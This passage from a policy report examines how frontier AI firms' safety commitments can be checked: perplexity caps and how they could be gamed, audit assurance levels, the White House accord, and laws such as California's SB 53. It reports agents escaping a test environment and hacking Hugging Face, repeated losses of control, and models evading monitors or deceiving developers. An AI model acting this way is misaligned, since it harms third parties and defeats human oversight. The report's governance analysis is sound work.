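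Comparing signatories without a common metric would need something like the Paris expert reviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows one difficulty with such reviews. The reviewers, who had a high level of access, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A government gives away much less by publishing its coal consumption. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

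### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They argued that without shared rules cautious companies would fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They backed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

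OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested the measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that modern AI systems get most of their intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that tracking this process is the key to understanding progress. He published OpenAI's figures even though they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

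Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, and lower is better. Suppose a model gave the three words that actually came next in a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives an average probability of 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that average, so here it is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss, and a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

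Comparing perplexity between companies takes more care because their models may split text into pieces of different lengths. A model that uses longer pieces makes fewer but harder guesses. Two models that find a passage equally predictable as a whole can have perplexities of 7.4 and 5.0 if one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 125. The choice of passage also matters. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, a commentary from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that Pachocki himself listed the difficulty of comparing companies as a drawback. They think an independent body could solve it fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text.

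With that done, perplexity, like tonnes, would have a common meaning and a value that others could check. A single perplexity threshold could replace the separate ones in companies' frameworks, and whether a model had crossed it would no longer depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant".

The rest of the proposal is less precise. Pachocki wants developers to stay within each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone", but perplexity cannot measure that ability. A company could therefore prove that it was within the limit and still dispute whether it was time to raise it. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

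### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures in return, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which companies reward a model for solving problems or writing code well. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures Kaplan used to show how much this omission matters. The capability scores are Anthropic's and combine several abilities. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 comes from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

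| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | The baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss set between o3 and GPT-4.5 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This is a serious problem for a limit based on loss alone, though Pachocki had asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" and had named progress outside the first stage of training as a weakness. Larsen and colleagues consider the problem a reason to add further limits but not to reject this one. They also think later training alone may be enough to turn today's models into an AI researcher better than any human, so a perplexity limit might not hold back the development that worries them most.

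Kaplan also argued that companies could get round a limit at almost no cost by changing their training so that the loss looks worse without making the model less capable. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick immediately, but subtler ones are harder to classify. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train its model to predict several words at once, which would also affect the loss.

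Kaplan's remaining objection was that if companies can't improve the first stage of training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he believes is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and said it had evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Emissions targets that cover only some sources have a similar problem, because a factory can cut its own total by buying its most polluting parts instead of making them.

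Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would give a fuller picture, but it would also bring back the problem of how to weight the measures. If one company has the lower loss and another has the model that is better at evading monitors, somebody must decide which is closer to the limit. Setting a separate limit on each measure and requiring companies to stay within all of them would avoid the need for weights.

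OpenAI and Anthropic would both be subject to any limits, so neither is a disinterested judge of the metric. Larsen and colleagues, who do not sell models, still favour a perplexity limit, provided that a reasonable third party judges whether companies have complied. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. A company that broke the limit, or waited until it was relaxed, could then catch up very quickly. They think the delay is worthwhile anyway, and would prefer to restrict research on training methods as well.

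They see only two ways to deal with gaming. Either outsiders trust the companies' good faith, or competent technical auditors read the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal any ability the company has hidden.

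## Auditors and insiders: checking what signatories do

Auditors with enough access to read a company's training methods could also check most other things that a signatory does out of public view. A third-party audit is an examination by an independent body with access to non-public information, ending in a stated conclusion. The auditor needs four things:

- a subject, such as one model, one release decision or the whole company
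- criteria, meaning the rule or standard to measure the subject against
- evidence, such as test logs, dated contracts and interviews with staff
- independence, so that the auditor loses nothing by reporting bad news

Company A promised 30 days of specialist testing before each release, so the subject of its audit is its five releases and the criterion is the 30 days. The testers' contracts and reports would show an auditor that one test lasted only 20 days. Company B could provide equally good records, but an auditor would struggle to use them because its promise of "such testing as it considers appropriate" sets no standard to measure them against.

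### Which company rules an auditor can use

Accountants met this problem long before AI, since companies also hire them to check things like carbon emissions and data security. The main international standard for such work is ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It allows an auditor to accept a job only if the criteria are "suitable", which means that they have five qualities:

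- relevance: they help the report's readers make decisions
- completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions
- reliability: different auditors looking at the same facts would reach reasonably consistent conclusions
- neutrality: they are free from bias
- understandability: readers can follow them

Readers must also have access to the criteria. A company may write its own, but the auditor has to examine them more sceptically than a law or a standard that a recognised expert body drew up in the open. Here is how some of the rules discussed so far would fare:

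| Rule | Would two auditors agree? | Main weakness as a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Company A: specialists test every model for 30 days | Yes, from contracts and dates | Incomplete, because it doesn't specify which dangers they look for |
| Company B: "such testing as it considers appropriate" | Only if both accept the company's opinion | Irrelevant to readers, because the company then always passes |
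| xAI, August 2025: the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Yes, if xAI shows them the questions | Open to bias, because xAI chose the questions |
| OpenAI: safeguards apply once a model gives novices "meaningful" help | In clear cases | Unreliable near the threshold |
| Nvidia: pauses development "when necessary" | No | Unreliable |

An auditor who followed ISAE 3000 would have to reject company B or first ask it for a firmer rule. So a company that seriously intends to hire an auditor has a reason to write precise rules, and that precision may do as much good as the audit. OpenAI, for example, could decide before a test which study it will run and which result will count as meaningful help.

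Discretionary language leaves the auditor less to check. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company go ahead if it "otherwise" judges its security to be adequate. An auditor could confirm that the right people made that judgement, recorded it and had the test results, but the framework gives no criterion for deciding whether they judged correctly.

### The company's own document or an outside standard

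An audit against a company's own document checks adherence, one of the four things "compliance" can mean. Company A fails this audit once in five releases. Company B passes every time, if an auditor accepts the job at all.

If an outside standard required 25 days of specialist testing, the order would reverse, with company A passing on four releases out of five and company B on none.

What the second audit shows depends on where the 25 days came from. If the signatories had agreed that "proper" testing means 25 days, the audit would show whether each company is keeping the shared pledge. If the figure came from experts' estimates of how long it takes to find a dangerous ability, the audit would be evidence of whether the testing is adequate, but only as good as the estimate. If testers actually needed 40 days, they would miss the danger at a company that passed the audit.

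Checking whether a company's written framework is faithful to the shared principles requires an auditor only if the company keeps part of it confidential, as the Seoul commitments allow.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for audits in which third parties both rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public ...". These standards include regulations, industry best practices and the company's own policies. Brundage and colleagues stress that audits can achieve little without meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them, and neither is well developed for severe risks from AI.

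### What companies have promised, and what outsiders have reviewed

Few of the Seoul signatories promise an audit in their frameworks. G42 commits to external audits every year. Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review about once a year, but the review checks whether the company followed its procedures and excludes substantive outcomes. Most of the others promise little beyond consulting outside experts or letting them test some models. New Zealand's agencies are in a similar position because the government has not taken up the proposal for non-binding audits of the Algorithm Charter.

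Anthropic limits its outside review to procedure, which is easy to defend. A reviewer has suitable criteria for judging whether a test took place on time, whether the Responsible Scaling Officer approved a release and whether the board received a report. There is no agreed standard for judging whether the safeguards were good enough, but that is the more important question. In October 2024 Anthropic reported, in its own account of its first year under the policy, that it had finished one round of tests three days late. An outside reviewer of procedure would catch a lapse like that, but could miss that a punctual test was too easy.

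Brundage and colleagues concluded that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Companies that gave more access did so under private contracts, and they could influence the timing and scope of the evaluation and what the evaluator published. Outsiders studied what models can do far more often than how companies make decisions.

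Some published reviews came closer to checking compliance. METR examined Anthropic's assessment of the risk that one of its models would sabotage people's work. It broadly agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning. Outside experts reviewed the safety work behind OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed, which changed what they released. These reviews provide evidence about particular models and arguments, but none set out to establish whether a company had kept to its framework as a whole.

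### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, since an auditor who spends three weeks with a model and one who spends three years inside the company can both write "we found no problems". Their cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
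|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model's outputs, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
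| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision, as it happens | Collusion between several parties; tampered monitoring tools or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Company A's rushed test shows how the levels differ. An AAL-1 auditor would largely take the company's word that specialists had 30 days with every model. An AAL-2 auditor would check the records of some releases. If the auditor picked two of the five at random, there would be a 40% chance of checking the rushed one. An AAL-3 auditor would be watching when the company cut the test short, and could object before the release.

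The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The researchers thought that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027, and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. They intend AAL-4 for cases like an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other was trying to cheat.

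The paper also warns against abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company as a whole. An audit might correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well protected but miss that staff use a more capable version with no filters, or that the model weights are on a poorly guarded server. Or the company might give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit, making the report out of date. The paper therefore recommends that audits cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, and that findings lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

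Auditing all of a company's models would be a good way to check whether it follows its framework, because most frameworks apply to every model above a certain capability level, including those not on sale. It would also be much more work. A procedural review of one release takes a few weeks, but to conclude that a company has kept to its framework, an auditor must know about every model it has.

### Cost, secrecy and who pays the auditor

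Audit fees are small for any company that can afford to train a frontier model, so staff time and delayed launches are probably the greater expense. A more serious problem is that only some companies may pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that selective participation could put careful developers at a disadvantage and leave the public exposed to the least careful. Under a voluntary scheme, the only remedy is for customers and insurers to insist on seeing an audit.

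Auditors are also scarce. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to carry out California's frontier AI law, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". If demand grows faster than expertise, companies will be able to buy audits that are little more than checklists.

Concerns about secrecy are a stronger reason not to publish audits than not to hold them. Model weights and details of weapons tests could do great harm if they leaked, and companies reasonably fear that an auditor that also works for a rival will pass on what it learns. In other industries, when one firm considers buying another, a "clean team" may study the target's confidential data but takes no part in decisions where the data would create a conflict of interest. Auditors of AI companies could likewise work on the premises, on monitored devices.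 For the most sensitive material, software can let an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, though Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried this only on small systems not in real use.

Even if these methods work, they protect the secrets by giving the public only a summary. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which was heavily redacted, had this limitation. Readers of such a report have to trust the auditor, so it matters who pays for the audit.

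The company under examination usually pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounts were fraudulent, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They propose that auditors disclose financial ties, work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. From AAL-3 upwards, they want someone other than the company to pay.

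The researchers ask only that auditors at AAL-2 spread their revenue across clients, which will be hard in an industry this small. A frontier AI specialist working equally for six developers would get about 17% of its income from each, and a harsh report on one could drive away the others. Auditors with other business, such as large accounting firms, could better afford to lose a client but know less about AI. The researchers also recommend a body to supervise auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. Supervision seems more likely to work than diversification, because auditors would risk losing their accreditation as well as their clients.

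Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, and would benefit if audits became normal. The paper classes METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as one of the first AAL-1 audits, and three of its authors work at METR. But it acknowledges that an audit at that level can detect little, and notes that some other professions would not call it an audit.

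### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page text calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
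2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Banks and listed companies have long worked in a similar way. This approach fills gaps that SaferAI found in AI companies' frameworks, particularly on internal audit.

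The accord is voluntary and has no penalty for breaking it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it, and that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

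The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
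| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated roadmap for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to review compliance |

Outsiders can check some of these promises as they checked the Seoul deadline, if the companies announce what they have done. But the accord sets no date for finishing the work, so an auditor hired on 31 December could take years to report without breaching it. The promise about the board is weaker still. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as writing that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

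The auditors' task is also unsettled. News reports describe it variously as checking the companies' controls, checking whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and monitoring "model safety". These tasks differ, because a model could work as its designers intended and still be dangerous, and a company's controls could run as planned without being strict enough. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", but Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined these areas.

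The companies write the criteria for their own audits, and those criteria are not due until a month after the companies hire the auditors. The standards due on 31 January are each company's "minimum internal standards", so an audit against them would show whether the company follows its own rules. The accord has the companies meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, and Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with them through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. The government's role in deciding what the standards contain is unclear. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering "model control and accountability" among other subjects. The task force has 120 days from 15 October to finish its work, so its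 deadline falls in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies' standards are due.

Three of the six, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also plan to set up their own standards body. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, it would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents and would certify outside auditors. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the industry body that regulates American stockbrokers. Unlike FINRA, it would not answer to a federal agency. The companies had wanted federal oversight until a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. If the plan goes ahead, some of the audited companies will have founded the body that certifies their auditors.

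The audit results may not become public. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, and the December dates include no public report. The companies have to announce only their roadmap. A board can still do a great deal with a critical report, and it may get franker advice if the report is private. But outsiders would learn that an audit had taken place without learning what it found.

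Auditors may not even be sure who signed. Reports in September named xAI as the sixth company, with Elon Musk signing, while those in December named SpaceX, which Musk also runs. If the signatory is SpaceX, the committee that reviews compliance would belong to the board of a company that also builds rockets and satellites, and the auditor would need to know which parts of the company count as its AI business. The published terms also don't tie the audits to the frontier safety frameworks that all six companies, counting xAI, wrote under the Seoul commitments. An auditor could use a framework as a criterion only if the company agreed.

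### What insiders can add

Employees see problems earlier than an auditor working from samples, and they see some that the auditor would miss. In September, as Duball recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before one of those models hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The newspaper had seen emails in which executives called for faster testing, and it reported that the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. An auditor with AAL-1 access would probably not have seen those emails.

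Insider evidence has weaknesses too. An employee sees only one part of the company, may have a grievance, and may not know why a decision went the other way. Somebody has chosen which emails reach a newspaper. An auditor can treat such evidence as a lead and ask for the rest of the record. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels through which staff can report concerns. At the highest level, they would add rewards for staff who reveal stolen models or unaccounted computing power.

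A dispute at OpenAI shows how these channels can fail. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

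Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can share information for good reasons and still break a reasonable rule, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more harshly against people whose message it dislikes. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages to METR and the policy in force at the time, and to know how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who did not work on safety.

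The case matters for audits whichever side is right. At AAL-2 and above, auditors rely on interviews with staff in several departments, and staff who think a candid answer could get them fired will give cautious ones. But if employees share whatever they like, companies will give auditors less access. Brundage and colleagues suggest written agreements that define in advance what an auditor may examine and how it may use the information, with independent mediators to settle disputes quickly. Such an agreement could also list what employees may tell the auditor without asking permission, to avoid disputes afterwards.

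## Laws that hold companies to their own published rules

A company that breaks its own safety rules faces no penalty under the Seoul commitments or the White House accord, but California, New York and the European Union now have laws that can penalise it. The California and New York laws require a company to publish a framework, leave much of the content to the company, and fine it for departing from what it wrote. Braithwaite proposed something similar for company accounts in 1982, but he wanted an agency to approve each company's rules before they took effect.

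Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal data to post a privacy policy covering certain topics and to follow it. A site can comply with a policy that says it "may share" data with its partners, which commits it to very little.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that trained an equally capable model with less computing would fall outside the law. Starting by January 2027, the state's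 Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

Under the act, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten topics. These include its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic. The act sets no risk thresholds itself and does not require anyone to hire an assessor. A company could cover the topic of outside assessors by writing that it decides case by case whether to involve them.

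Several other duties do not depend on the company's wording:

| Duty | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a new model's risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played | By the day of release | The public |
| Publish a materially changed framework, with a justification | Within 30 days | The public |
| Summarise the risks of using models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
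| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or the relevant authority in the urgent cases |

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

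A company that breaches any of these duties, or its own framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog that spots a breach can complain but cannot sue for it.

The act also bars companies from punishing employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. The protection does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so a researcher who took a concern to METR, as in the dispute over the three dismissals at OpenAI, could not rely on it.

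### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended version she signed in March 2026 closely resembles California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

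The most important difference between New York's law and California's may be the regulator. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. That department already supervises banks and insurers. If it used these powers to specify what a threshold must contain, New York's law would become more demanding than California's without another vote in the legislature.

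The European Union goes further in setting the content of companies' rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

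That chapter requires a framework and specifies much of what goes into it. Signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they must normally define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and justify treating the risk below a given tier as acceptable. With some exceptions, they must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. OpenAI dropped mass manipulation as a critical risk from its voluntary framework in 2025, but it accepted a duty to assess that risk when it signed the Code.

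| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the content | The legislature lists topics; the company decides the rest | Much the same, but a regulator can add rules | The Code sets criteria; the company chooses tiers and methods that meet them |
| Who sees the framework | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The Commission's AI Office in full; the public may get only a summary |
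| What counts as a breach | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, departures from the framework | Much the same | Failure to meet the Act's duties, even if the company followed its own framework |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations, as the governor announced | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
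| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force; the Commission has had the power to fine since August 2026 |

In California, company A from the earlier example would violate the law by testing for 20 days because its framework promised 30. Company B's vague rule is almost impossible to violate, provided that the rest of its document covers the ten topics. New York would treat both companies as California does unless its regulator wrote stricter rules. The European AI Office could object to company B's framework before any test took place because the framework has no measurable tiers. It could also ask company A whether 20 days was long enough to find the danger.

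The European approach tests adequacy better but gives outsiders less to read. A signatory could satisfy the AI Office with a framework that the public never sees, and a non-profit that counts published frameworks would record that signatory as having none.

The American laws may also change or be struck down. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, is separately challenging a California law that requires summaries of training data, arguing that it compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports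 that experts fear an appeals court ruling could nullify other disclosure laws too. A duty to publish a framework would be more vulnerable to this argument than a ban on false statements, because American law has long allowed governments to punish commercial deception.

### One alleged breach, step by step

The first test of SB 53 came within weeks. The Midas Project, the non-profit that had graded companies after the Paris summit, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute in Fortune. It has four steps:

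1. The clause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions, when the model reached a "High" level of hacking ability.
2. The conduct. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on cybersecurity and released it without those safeguards.
3. The company's reading. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". It said that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that the model lacked this autonomy.
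4. The result. On the Midas Project's reading, High hacking ability is enough, and OpenAI broke its framework on the day of release. On OpenAI's reading, both conditions must hold, and it did not.

The two sides agree on the hacking level and on which safeguards were missing, so the case depends mainly on whether the clause has one condition or two. The document is public, so outsiders can judge that question without inside information. If OpenAI's reading prevailed, the dispute would move to whether the model lacked autonomy, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence on that. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

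A company that honestly misreads its own framework could still be liable. The act's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failure to follow a framework. Good faith might, however, reduce the fine, which depends on severity.

The case also shows a gap in the rule on revisions. If OpenAI had added the second condition to the clause the night before the release, it would have had 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. Readers would have spent up to a month comparing the model with a rule that no longer applied.

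The Midas Project's second complaint, in September 2026, concerned OpenAI's Astra models. It alleged that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint should be easier to settle than the first, because anyone can check whether the assessments are public, and if they are not, OpenAI would have to argue that it never promised them. But neither complaint can lead to a fine unless the Attorney General sues.

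### The Hugging Face incident

When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, he relied on other laws. His case concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's agents, running on experimental models, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face got in touch. OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it has lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

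None of this triggered SB 53, according to Politico reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The act's definitions help to explain why. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the act defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Agents that steal data without hurting anyone can therefore fall outside the reporting duty.

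The duty to follow the framework has no such minimum. If OpenAI's published framework had promised to contain its test models, breaking that promise could have been a violation however little harm followed. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but it uses the allegation to support claims of public nuisance and unfair competition.

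Bonta may have preferred these claims because they offer stronger remedies. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants an injunction, the surrender of gains, and $2,500 for each violation. The $2,500 looks small next to SB 53's $1 million, but California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a company misled. If a court did so here and found 10,000 such people, the maximum would be $25 million. OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces.

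A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group relies on California's computer-crime law, which it is trying to enforce through the state's Unfair Competition Law. The group also cites a new rule that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The group does not have to show that OpenAI broke a promise, because the same ban on unauthorised access applies to every company. It must show that it was itself injured, and it points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack.

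After the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted better cybersecurity throughout model development to stop models from getting around internal controls. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Both motives are plausible, and the proposal would address a real gap either way.

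### Misleading the public

Laws against deceptive business practices hold companies to what they publish without requiring them to publish anything. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Since the late 1990s, it has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

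According to Bot Mutiny, the FTC had confirmed by 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others over possible harm to consumers. CBS News reported in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios then reported that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation does not establish wrongdoing, and the FTC has not accused either company of breaking a framework. But subpoenas can obtain test records that a rubric or website search could not.

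State attorneys general have been quicker to sue. Florida accused OpenAI of deceptive practices in June, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more state lawsuits on 14 October. Many of the claims in those eight resemble claims in earlier cases against Meta over teenagers' use of social media, so the new lawsuits will probably reveal little about frontier safety frameworks.

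A deception case depends on the impression a company gives, so vague wording is less useful as a defence. Company B could follow its testing rule and still mislead customers if it advertised "rigorous safety testing" but spent two days on each model. Bonta's complaint similarly contrasts OpenAI's public assurances about strict control and constant oversight of its experiments with what he says happened.

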